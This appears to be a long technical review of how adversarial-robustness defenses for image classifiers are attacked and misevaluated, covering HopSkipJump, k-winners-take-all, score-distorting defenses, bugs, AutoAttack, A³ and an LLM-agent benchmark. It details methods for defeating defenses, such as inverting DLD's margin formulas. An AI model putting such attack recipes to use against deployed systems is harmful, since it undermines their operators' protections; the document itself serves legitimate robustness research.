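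HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, uses labels to estimate a direction:

1. Search the line between a misclassified image and the clean one by repeated halving, to find a point on the boundary.
2. Query the labels of many random points close to it.
3. Average the directions to those points, counting a direction as positive if the label is wrong and negative if it is right.
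4. Move along the average into the wrong class, shortening the step if the label becomes correct, and return to the first step.

If the boundary is flat, the average in the third step is perpendicular to it, apart from sampling noise. The average is surprisingly accurate for the information it uses. With 100 random points on a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about 0.14, and using scores at the same points would raise it only to about 0.18. The search for the boundary adds perhaps 10 to 20 queries per round.

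To attack a detector this way, the attacker counts a rejection as a correct answer. Both attacks need a starting image that the whole defense accepts and mislabels, such as a clean image of another class. They can also end at a part of the boundary that is not the closest one, so repeating them from other starting images helps.

### k-winners-take-all

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked the gradient on purpose to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". Most networks use the ReLU activation function, which sets a layer's negative values to zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A fixed fraction γ determines k, so with γ = 0.1 a layer of 1,000 values keeps 100.

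Suppose a layer outputs (0.9, 0.50, 0.51, 0.1) and k is 2. The function keeps the first and third values. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 0.52, the function keeps the second value instead of the third. If the next layer multiplies the second and third values by 4 and −4, their combined contribution jumps from −2.04 to 2.08. With ReLU, which keeps both values, it would move from −0.04 to 0.04.

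Xiao and colleagues show that these jumps lie closer together as layers get wider, and grow larger as γ gets smaller. Training still works because the jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image changes. Xiao and colleagues also argued that BPDA would fail, because every layer would need a smooth stand-in and the errors would add up.

They assumed that an attack without gradients must be weaker than one that uses them. To test for masking, they used images made against a separately trained copy of the network and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if they start training from different weights. The white-box results also suggested a problem, because the Carlini-Wagner attack and another attack that minimizes ℓ2 distance did almost as well as attacks designed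 for the ℓ∞ budget, when they should have done much worse.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original test, and found some adversarial examples, but only by chance. A normal step crosses many of the tiny flat stretches in the loss and lands on one with a largely unrelated value, so 400 steps amount to something like 400 random tries. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* shows this on five images. A version of PGD that returned its last point fooled the network on none of them, while one that returned the best point it had found fooled it on two.

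The successful attack smoothed the loss. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues estimated a direction from 20,000 random points, drawn from a normal distribution around the current image with a standard deviation of 8/255. Many of those points lie outside the perturbation budget, which is allowed because they only supply the direction. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 13.1% to 0% for the plain model, and almost as far for the adversarially trained one.

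This takes 2 million evaluations per image. At 10,000 evaluations a second, one image would take over three minutes and 1,000 images more than two days. Much of this computation may be unnecessary, since Gao and colleagues' 40,000 ordinary PGD steps did almost as well.

The paper is unclear about what the attack averaged. The text describes a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from finite differences, but the printed formula averages the model's own gradients:

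g(x) = (2 / σM) Σ [∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ)]

Here M is the number of points, σ is their standard deviation, and the sum runs over M/2 random changes δ. Averaging gradients gives the same direction as averaging score differences when the loss is continuous, but not when it has jumps, because gradients contain no information about the jumps. In the rounding example, the average gradient is zero because every gradient is zero, but averaging score differences still gives the slope.

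The text is more likely to be right, because Tramèr and colleagues call the attack black-box again in their exercises and the division by σ belongs in a formula for score differences. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) averaged true gradients at random points around the image. In eight comparisons on k-WTA networks, this lowered accuracy by 14 to 25 percentage points, but accuracy remained between 15% and 46%. The missing jumps could explain the remaining accuracy, although the number of random points may matter too.

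### Why random defenses are harder to query

Randomness hampers query attacks because the scores they compare often differ only slightly. Suppose a candidate image lowers the true loss by 0.05, and each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one query per image, the attack ranks the candidate and the current image correctly only 64% of the time. Averaging 50 queries per image raises this to 99%, but takes 50 times as many queries. A search that keeps its best score can also get stuck after one lucky result, because later candidates that are truly better look worse.

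In Javeri and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the image cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 80.5%. Adding noise to the logits cut it to 64.1%, and multiplying the logits by a random number cut it to 47.3%. The attack had at most 1,000 queries and did not average.

Randomized defenses also hinder decision-based attacks, which make most of their queries near the decision boundary, where labels are least stable. One wrong label can make the binary search keep the wrong half of its interval. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that randomized models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. A failed query attack is therefore weak evidence that a randomized defense is robust, and an attacker who has the weights can instead average gradients over the randomness (expectation over transformation, or EOT).

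### Defenses that distort the scores

Some recent defenses are designed only to stop attackers who query a model over the internet. They change the scores the classifier returns but leave the classifier and its labels alone. One of these, AAA, divides the range of possible margins into intervals and reverses the direction of the scores within each, so a change that brings the attacker closer to success appears to do the opposite. Fu, Guo and Luo (*Dashed Line Defense*, 2026) broke AAA by reversing the search direction whenever the search stalled. On one ImageNet network, this cut the accuracy of AAA's simplest version from 79.9% to 17.5%.

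Their own defense, DLD, makes the scores misleading in both directions. Let L be the true margin, the gap between the top two scores, and let B be the start of its interval, whose length is τ. DLD returns one of two values:

- high: B + hτ + (1 − h)(L − B)
- low: B + hτ − h(L − B)

A fixed pattern of narrow strips within the interval determines which one. The table shows some results for τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the values Fu and colleagues used.

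| True margin | Returned margin | Response of an attacker who wants a small margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.90 | Starting point |
| 2.85 | 0.95 | Accepts |
| 2.70 | 3.69 | Rejects, although it is better |
| 2.60 | 1.02 | Rejects, although it is better |

After accepting an image that scores 0.95, the attacker rejects every better image in the same interval. Fu and colleagues tested four rules for accepting candidates in Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 2,500 queries per image. The table gives accuracy for one network.

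| Rule | No defense | AAA, simplest version | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction after 23 failures | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Accept a worse candidate half the time | 36.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates less and less often | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

The 60.9% accuracy that Fu and colleagues treat as DLD's worst case mostly reflects a weak attack, because simulated annealing leaves even the undefended network at 58.1%.

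A much better attack follows from the formulas. Low values always fall in the part of the interval up to B + hτ, and high values fall above it. Anyone who knows τ and h can therefore tell which formula produced a returned margin D, and solve it for the true one:

- if D is at most B + hτ: L = B + (B + hτ − D) / h
- otherwise: L = B + (D − B − hτ) / (1 − h)

For example, a returned margin of 3.69 gives (3.69 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 2.70. The attacker doesn't need to know the pattern of strips or make any extra queries. Ordinary Square Attack on the recovered margins would behave as it does on the undefended network, where it left 1.6% accuracy. An attacker who didn't know τ and h could probably estimate them by gradually changing one image into another and plotting the returned margins.

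Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) is harder to invert. For each query, it uses the classifier's own gradients to choose new probabilities, so that the slope an attacker would estimate points away from the true one. It keeps the top label and is meant to change the probabilities by at most 0.5 in total. On ImageNet the average change was 0.58, perhaps because the defense rescales the probabilities afterwards. Changes this large noticeably distort the confidence scores users get. On CIFAR-10, GCD cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%.

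On ten CIFAR-10 images, the visible gradient differed from the true one by only 25° to 28° on average during an attack. An attacker who could follow the visible gradient would still make almost 90% of the normal progress with each small step. Square Attack nevertheless seems to get stuck, since its successful runs took only 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defense.

Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet network, and neither did better than unmodified Square Attack, which succeeded 33.8% of the time, apparently at the same budget. EOT, which averaged ten outputs per image, succeeded 24.0% of the time, and an attack that reverses direction when it stalls succeeded 30.1% of the time. EOT could not have helped because GCD returns the same output every time, so nine of every ten queries were wasted.

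Neither paper tests an attack that uses only labels, although Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DLD has no effect on such attacks. HopSkipJump would work on either defense exactly as it does on the undefended model. It is even easier for an attacker with the weights, who can ignore the altered scores and run PGD on the classifier. The defenses leave the labels unchanged, so every image that fools the classifier also fools the defended system. This doesn't refute the papers, which claim protection only against attackers who rely on scores, but it means neither defense makes the classifier itself more robust.

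## Bugs in the code and errors in the evaluation

A bug that stops an attack from working is easy to miss because it makes the defense look better, while most bugs make a program's results noticeably worse. The researchers who built the defense therefore have little reason to look for it. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in how someone applied them. An attacker who finds the mistake can sometimes break the defense by changing one line of code and rerunning the original evaluation.

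The mistake may be in the defense, in the attack code or in the scoring.

| Place | Mistake | How it shows | Single change that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | A step has a zero or unstable gradient | Accuracy is above chance at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 | Remove the step, or use BPDA, during the attack |
| Defense | A step's gradient points the wrong way | Accuracy rises under attack | Reverse the direction of the attack's steps |
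| Attack | PGD leaves out the sign of the gradient | The image hardly changes | Put the sign back |
| Attack | The budget is in the wrong units or norm | The largest change in the finished images isn't ε | Measure the change from the clean image |
| Attack | There are too few steps | The loss is still improving at the end | Double the number of steps |
| Attack | Part of the gradient is cut off | The loss doesn't rise as the gradient predicts | Take one step along the gradient and compare |
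| Attack | The code returns only the last image | Some earlier steps had fooled the model | Keep the best image from any step |
| Scoring | The attack ran on the undefended model | Accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows | Run the same attack on the whole defense |
| Scoring | The result is an average over attacks | One attack does far better than the reported figure | Take the worst result for each image |

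The original attack on the detector that attacks its own inputs was weaker because it left out the sign. The original attack on Pang and colleagues' ensemble was weaker because it used too few steps. Missing gradient paths undermined several attacks on diffusion purifiers.

### Error-correcting codes

In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami (2019) borrow an idea from the transmission of signals over noisy channels. They give each class a codeword, a row of +1s and −1s, and train the model to output the row for the correct class. In an ordinary classifier, each codeword in effect contains a single 1, so any two differ in only two places. In the 32-place version that Tramèr and colleagues later attacked, any two codewords differ in 16 places, so the right codeword is still the nearest after seven outputs flip. Four separate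 networks produce eight outputs each, because networks that share no weights make fewer of the same errors.

The raw outputs z first pass through tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Class k, with codeword Cₖ, then gets the score

max(tanh(z) · Cₖ, 0)

and its probability is its share of the total. Take four classes with the codewords (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and suppose tanh gives (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, −0.2). The products are 2.4, 1.2, 1.0 and −1.0, so the probabilities are 0.52, 0.26, 0.22 and 0. The first class wins even though the last output has the wrong sign.

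Picking the largest product is the same as picking the nearest codeword. If s is the output and N the number of places, then ‖s − Cₖ‖² = ‖s‖² + N − 2(s · Cₖ), which is smallest when s · Cₖ is largest. Tramèr and colleagues print the nearest-codeword rule with argmax in front of the distance instead of argmin, which would return the farthest codeword.

The defense's code takes the logarithm of the class scores and feeds the result into softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss then takes another logarithm. Softmax starts by exponentiating, so mathematically it undoes the first logarithm, which may be there because ready-made attacks expect logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, these calculations can destroy the gradient. If a raw output is 10, its tanh differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁹ and rounds to exactly 1. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², which is now zero, so no gradient gets back to the network.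 And if all the outputs match one codeword exactly, every other class scores exactly 0, because the codewords are perpendicular. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity and its slope is infinite. Multiplying that slope by tanh's slope of zero gives NaN (not a number).

The published MNIST results contained signs of these problems. The defense kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, so it failed the gray-image check from the 2019 guidelines. Verma and Swami interpreted the drop in accuracy at that budget as evidence against gradient masking. The 32-place model also had 100% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 85.8% with heavy random noise. The budgets may differ, but an attack that lowers accuracy less than random noise does should be checked for errors.

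As described earlier, removing the S-shaped function and the logarithm and switching to the margin loss cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to under 20%. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell how much the loss contributed and how much came from removing the two functions. Tramèr and colleagues then ran the attack 45 times per image, targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts. Each run took 100 steps and counted as a success if any step succeeded, which brought accuracy below 5%. In the original paper, an ordinary network with softmax kept 7.0% accuracy under PGD, so the codewords seem to have added no robustness.

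Rounding can mask gradients even in an undefended model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting ballots that were often so confident that their two probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0, which gave attacks a zero gradient. A modified loss on the logits solved the problem. Rounding hardly matters when outputs are less extreme. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a loss designed to minimize rounding errors on five adversarially trained MNIST networks. Attacks using this loss lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points more than attacks using cross-entropy.

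### Sabre: four versions, four small changes

Sabre, which Diallo and Patras presented at a leading security conference in 2024, filters an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. Two of their other results could not have come from a working attack. One was an accuracy of 92.66% at a budget of 0.5. The other was a rise in accuracy on a speech dataset, from 83.57% on clean inputs to 95.68% under PGD. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so a working attack can't raise accuracy. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a picture of the results, and it identified both problems.

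Diallo and Patras changed the code after each of his first three attacks.

| Version | What stopped the attack | Carlini's change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | BPDA replaced the filter's own, usable gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| First revision | A rounding step had a reversed slope | Add BPDA around that step | 0% on CIFAR-10, 79% on MNIST |
| Second revision | Rounding to eight levels gave a zero gradient | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
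| Third revision | Unknown | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The first row is another case in which BPDA did worse than a component's own gradient.

The reversed slope in the second row came from an attempt to make rounding differentiable. Apart from scaling, the function returns the nearest whole number minus c · x, where c is a small constant. With c = 0.01, an input of 3.2 becomes 2.968 and an input of 3.3 becomes 2.967. The output jumps up at each half but slopes gently down everywhere else, and the gradient reflects only the downward slope. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny slope in the wrong direction makes every step go the wrong way. On MNIST, this version turns each pixel fully black or white. A 2017 paper had reported 87% for that step alone, so Sabre's 79% isn't a success either.

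The last break is the least well understood. PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini tried stepping in the opposite direction. This worked, but he offers only guesses about why.

Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters more strongly when it finds more noise, so an attacked input can come out cleaner than an untouched one. That may explain the rise in accuracy, but it also means that the attack was helping the defense. They accepted that adversarial examples must exist at a budget of 0.5, but said that no attack is guaranteed to find them. That is true, and it is why a high score at that budget is evidence that the attack was weak. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed for Sabre to future work.

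### Attack code that is too weak

Attacks with the same name can perform very differently in different libraries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tests 102 attacks on nine networks and scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result any of them achieved, over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, a self-adjusting version of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Such gaps often came from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some attacks crashed because of faulty initialization or wrongly numbered labels.

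Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used libraries returned the image from the last step even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. This discarded a successful adversarial example for 23% of images when they reran the original attack on k-winners-take-all, and for 33% on a defense with random image transformations.

Evaluations often apply the perturbation budget in the wrong units. Many networks expect pixel values rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On CIFAR-10 the original standard deviation is about 0.25, so an attack that applies a limit of 8/255 after the rescaling can change each original value by only about 2/255. Using the wrong norm shrinks the budget even more. If an attack treats an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 as an ℓ2 limit, a change spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values moves each by only about 0.14/255.

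To find out whether part of the gradient is missing, an evaluator can compare it with the measured change in the loss. If g is the gradient and v = g/‖g‖ is its direction, then

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η

should be close to ‖g‖. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defense for ImageNet classifiers, uses random directions for v, finds small mismatches, and concludes that the gradients aren't masked. This is weak evidence. The median gradient had a length of 1.67, so on an image 224 pixels wide the slope along a random direction is only about 0.004. If the reported mismatches of 0.001 to 0.01 are absolute differences, they are about as large as the slope itself. The largest η was 0.01, which changes each value by less than a hundredth of a brightness step. Sabre's reversed rounding would pass at that distance, because between jumps the function really does slope down. The test should include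 values of η as large as a step of the attack.

Another way to test attack code is to plant adversarial examples for it to find. Zhang and colleagues did this with *Ensemble everything everywhere*, retraining the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack passed this test only 60% of the time.

### Attack code that is too strong

Zhang and colleagues' own first attack had the opposite fault. It ran up to 20 rounds of PGD and limited each round's change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the clean image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured total changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. Fort, who had co-designed the defense, found the error when he couldn't reproduce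 the attack with his own code.

The correction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from near zero to about 14%, still far below the published figure. Fort reports a preliminary figure of over 20% for a stronger version of the model. He also argues that some successful attacks within the budget change what people see. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, agreed with the model that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain, but two chosen images aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

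Zhang and colleagues now save their finished images to disk and score them with a separate program that contains only the original defense and data, so an error in the attack can't carry over into the score.

### Errors in the scoring

DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defenses, generated adversarial examples on undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. Carlini (2019) objects in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that this measures only whether attacks transfer, although DEEPSEC's designers called their test white-box.

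Recent defenses for CLIP follow the same practice. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, average an image's features over noisy copies and push the original features towards that average and beyond. Accuracy stayed at about 60% as the attack budget rose from 1/255 to 16/255. But they ran every attack on CLIP alone, without the defense, as the designers of six earlier defenses had done. They state this openly, and it makes the defenses comparable, but the results are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defense. A proper test looks feasible, since the defense runs CLIP's image encoder only 14 times per image and almost every part of the defense has a gradient.

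Malik and colleagues found a subtler error in that earlier work, which they call label leakage. Even when CLIP misclassifies a clean image, an untargeted attack pushes the image away from its true class. A defense that reverses the push can move the image past its starting point and into the true class. The evaluator then counts a success on an image that CLIP misclassified before the attack. In their tests of earlier defenses, this raised accuracy under attack to as high as 85.3%, although CLIP's clean accuracy was 66.5%. The same correction fixed almost none of these images without a prior attack. The error was smaller at one defense's published settings, between 0.5 and 4.5 points.

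Their remedy is to attack only the images that CLIP classifies correctly. But a randomized defense may classify an image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so Zhang and colleagues attack every image. Counting the clean image as one of the attacks and keeping the worst result for each image works whether or not the defense is randomized. Neither remedy fixes the underlying problem, which is that the attack doesn't take the defense's correction into account. An attacker who knew about the correction wouldn't push in a direction that it reverses.

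Another error is to average a defense's accuracy over several attacks. If three attacks leave 90%, 90% and 0% accuracy, the average is 60%, but an attacker would use the third. DEEPSEC averaged in this way across attacks built for different norms.

Another error was to compare percentages of different totals, which made a weaker one-step attack look better than its iterative version against an adversarially trained network. The one-step attack's 39% success rate was measured on only the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended network, so it had about 52 successes. The iterative attack's 16.3% was measured on all 1,000 images, so it had 163.

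### What a bug-based break proves

If a corrected attack fools the unchanged defense within its budget, the reported accuracy is wrong, however trivial the bug was. The idea behind the defense may still be sound. Tramèr and colleagues say they don't claim that the techniques they broke have no merit, and that other versions might improve robustness. For example, Verma and Swami suggest combining their codewords with adversarial training, and we can't tell from the break how robust that would be. If the bug makes the defense compute something other than what its paper describes, the break may not test the idea at all. Correcting the scoring proves even less, because it removes the old figure without showing what a real attack would do.

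A repaired defense needs a new adaptive attack. Each revision of Sabre, for example, required a different change to the attack. It must also be clear which version of the defense a robustness claim refers to. Diallo and Patras first told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre that they had accidentally left out of the code. Later they removed it and said that this version matched their experiments. The two statements can't both be true, and the version without rounding scored 100% on CIFAR-10 under the original PGD test, while their paper had reported 93%.

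### Sending the authors the adversarial examples

Attackers often contact a defense's developers before publishing. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the developers of all thirteen defenses and offered them code or adversarial examples. Every group confirmed the result except one, which never replied.

Finished adversarial images are especially useful because the defense's authors can test them on their own copy of the defense without running or trusting the attack code. They need to check only the size of the change, the label the defense assigns and, if there is a detector, whether it accepts the image. Subtracting the clean images from the adversarial ones would have exposed the error in Zhang and colleagues' first attack.

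Carlini sent Diallo and Patras an advance copy of his criticisms and printed their reply in full. After the fourth break he also sent them adversarial examples, which they were unwilling to check despite several requests. The 4% figure therefore comes only from his own measurement.

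## How far the work can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from thirteen case studies that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that no tool, however sophisticated, will ever evaluate defenses comprehensively. They illustrate this with an informal no-free-lunch theorem, under which someone can build a weak defense to stop any given attack. Researchers have since tested the claim with three kinds of program: one that runs the same attacks on every defense, one that searches for a suitable attack, and one that reads the defense's code and writes an attack.

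### What the argument rules out

It is easy to build a weak defense that stops a fixed attack. For example, if the attack uses gradients and class scores, an undefended network can hide both by returning 1 for its top class and 0 for every other class, which leaves every label unchanged. Anyone who reads the code can delete that step and break the defense in minutes.

A program that reads the code could remove that step too. In the theorem, the attack is fixed before the defense is chosen. In a real evaluation, the attacker responds to an existing defense, as does a program that writes a new attack for each defense.

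Such a program is in effect a longer fixed attack, and if its computing time is limited, someone could probably design a defense around its weaknesses. The same is true of human attackers. Suppose a defense uses a robust classifier but returns a wrong label whenever the lowest bits of the pixels match a long random password, and its code contains only a cryptographic hash of that password. Every image then has an adversarial example within one brightness step, so the true robust accuracy is 0%, yet neither a person nor a program could find those examples by reading the code.

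The theorem is false if computing time is unlimited. Within a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take at most 17 brightness levels. A program that tried all 17³⁰⁷² (about 10³⁷⁸⁰) combinations would find any adversarial example among them. The theorem can therefore hold only for attackers with limited computing time, whether people or programs, and it doesn't show that people can do what programs can't.

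The case studies are better evidence. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, so the attack has to change from one defense to the next, but a person may not have to make those changes. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, so a program that chose well among those tools might have broken many of the same defenses.

### AutoAttack: the same four attacks every time

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 as a test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them fools the model:

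1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving and the last check left the step size alone.
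2. **Auto-PGD with a rescaled margin loss.** This attack runs once towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, treating the decision boundary as locally flat. It also tries nine target classes.
4. **Square Attack.** This runs once per image, with 5,000 queries.

The loss in the second attack, for true class y and target t, is

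−(Z_y − Z_t) / (a − (c + d)/2)

where a is the highest logit, and c and d are the third and fourth highest. With logits of 9, 6, 4 and 2, and the second class as the target, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a defense can't hide its gradient just by making its logits large.

The four attacks fail on different defenses. On the Max-Mahalanobis defense, accuracy was 89.48% under the first attack, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0% under the other two. On k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, but Square Attack cut it to 20.44%.

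Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used 180 restarts. A fixed test would therefore have exposed many inflated claims before publication, without anyone studying the defenses.

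Four of the defenses also appear in the 2020 case studies. Each table cell gives the earlier accuracy, then the accuracy under the new attack. The earlier figures differ between the columns, probably because the two groups used different budgets, models or baseline attacks.

| Defense (CIFAR-10) | AutoAttack | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 52.4% → 18.5% | 50.0% → 0.16% |
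| Max-Mahalanobis centers | 31.4% → 0% | 24% → under 0.5% |
| Pang and colleagues' diverse ensemble | 30.4% → 0% (ε = 0.02) | 48% → 0% (ε = 0.01) |
| ME-Net without adversarial training | 40.8% → 18.2% | 35% → 15% |

Tramèr and colleagues write that AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two of the four, where their own attacks succeeded completely. They don't name the two. One is clearly k-winners-take-all, but the other is unclear from these figures. Part of the gap on k-winners-take-all came from limited computing time, since Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts cut accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

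More basically, AutoAttack can't directly test a defense that rejects inputs, as five of the thirteen do. Its fixed losses can also be the wrong objective, as they are for networks with dummy classes. A public leaderboard ranks models by their AutoAttack scores, which gives authors a reason to keep whatever scores well, including masking that the four attacks in AutoAttack miss. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

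### A³: a search over known parts

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tried to automate the choice of attack. They noticed that hand-made adaptive attacks mostly combine the same parts in different ways, and counted nine objective functions in the attacks on the thirteen defenses. Their tool, A³ (Adaptive AutoAttack), searches through combinations of such parts.

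A³ can choose from eight attack algorithms, including PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, Square Attack and NES, and vary the number of steps, restarts and random draws. The loss can be targeted or untargeted and can use logits or probabilities. One loss option matches the logits of a clean image from another class. A³ can also change the network during the search, either by deleting any layer whose input and output have the same size or by applying BPDA with the identity or a small trained network as the substitute for a layer.

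The search runs as follows:

1. Try the possible network changes one after another with a default attack, and keep the version that is easiest to attack.
2. Test 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images. A statistical model uses the results so far to suggest the next combination.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and test again, until one attack remains.
4. Remove the images that this attack broke, and search for another attack on the rest. The usual result is a sequence of three attacks.

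A³ then tests the finished images on the original defense. On ten of 24 defended models, it succeeded on between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, it did about equally well, typically in half the time. That time excludes the search, which took between 40 minutes and almost 26 hours per model on one graphics card.

In one case, the A³ search removed a layer from a defense, a step that Tramèr and colleagues had taken by hand. Yao and colleagues started with a network that kept 5.16% accuracy under attack, then added JPEG compression and a gradient-masking layer called a reverse sigmoid. The combined defense kept 15.27% accuracy under AutoAttack. A³ removed the reverse sigmoid and reduced accuracy to 5.24%, so the additions had contributed almost no robustness.

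A³ also beat the hand-made attacks on one defense, a detector that rejects low-confidence inputs. The detector kept 77.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, which isn't built for detectors, and 31.6% under adaptive attacks by the detector's designers. A³ reduced its accuracy to 39.54% with the usual three attacks, but to 26.87% when Yao and colleagues allowed eight. The designers' main attack relied on a backtracking technique that A³ didn't have.

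People still did better on two other defenses. For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues removed NES from the search because it was already known to work. A³ found another attack that left 2.31% accuracy, compared with 0.16% for NES. On the detector that attacks its own inputs, A³ left 3.07% accuracy at 8/255, while the binary search that Tramèr and colleagues designed left 0%, although at a larger budget. A³ had picked a fairly weak form of PGD, which worked because it didn't make the network overconfident.

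The search can also stop too soon. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network with a perturbation limit of 4/255, A³ reduced accuracy to 63.56% when each attack ran for at most three seconds per image, its normal limit. With 30 seconds, it reduced accuracy to 17.70%. A user could not have known from the first result that more time would help, but someone who had looked at the jagged loss would have suspected that the gradients were useless.

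On five of the best adversarially trained models from the leaderboard, A³ and AutoAttack differed by less than 0.1 points, which is mildly reassuring about those models. But all the attacks A³ found for them were variants of Auto-PGD, so its list of parts may contain nothing better. Yao and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete, and in 2021 they thought full automation could not produce truly new attacks.

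### Agents that read the code

A language model can write any code, so it doesn't need a fixed list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether an agent built on such a model can break a defense by itself. It contains 51 defense implementations from real research code and 24 simplified versions of published defenses, rewritten for a Google self-study course to make them easy to analyze.

The agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return altered images. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on clean images. A perfect score may be impossible under this rule. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, has 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. That is just over half, so even AutoAttack would count as a failure.

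Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The benchmark's designers therefore built an agent that works through four stages:

1. **Forward pass.** Turn the defense into a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities.
2. **Differentiable version.** Make gradients flow through that function.
3. **One-step attack.** Run FGSM to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
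4. **Iterated attack.** Extend it to many steps, as in PGD.

The preprint reports how many of the 51 real defenses each model got through each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable version | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterated attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

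Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defenses, and 20 of those failures came at the first stage, before it attacked anything. Many defenses alter the image with complicated Python code that was hard to rewrite as array operations. With some randomized defenses, the agent produced a correct version but failed to identify it as correct, because its outputs never exactly matched the original's.

Old software was another obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that it doesn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35 defenses.

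The later failures had more to do with attack design. The agent got stuck on nine defenses at the second stage, nearly always because a component had no obvious differentiable replacement. It got stuck on another nine at the third stage because the gradient existed but was useless. In one case, it had wrapped the whole non-differentiable part in a block and written a gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels. At the last stage, the agent never worked out how to repair a masked gradient.

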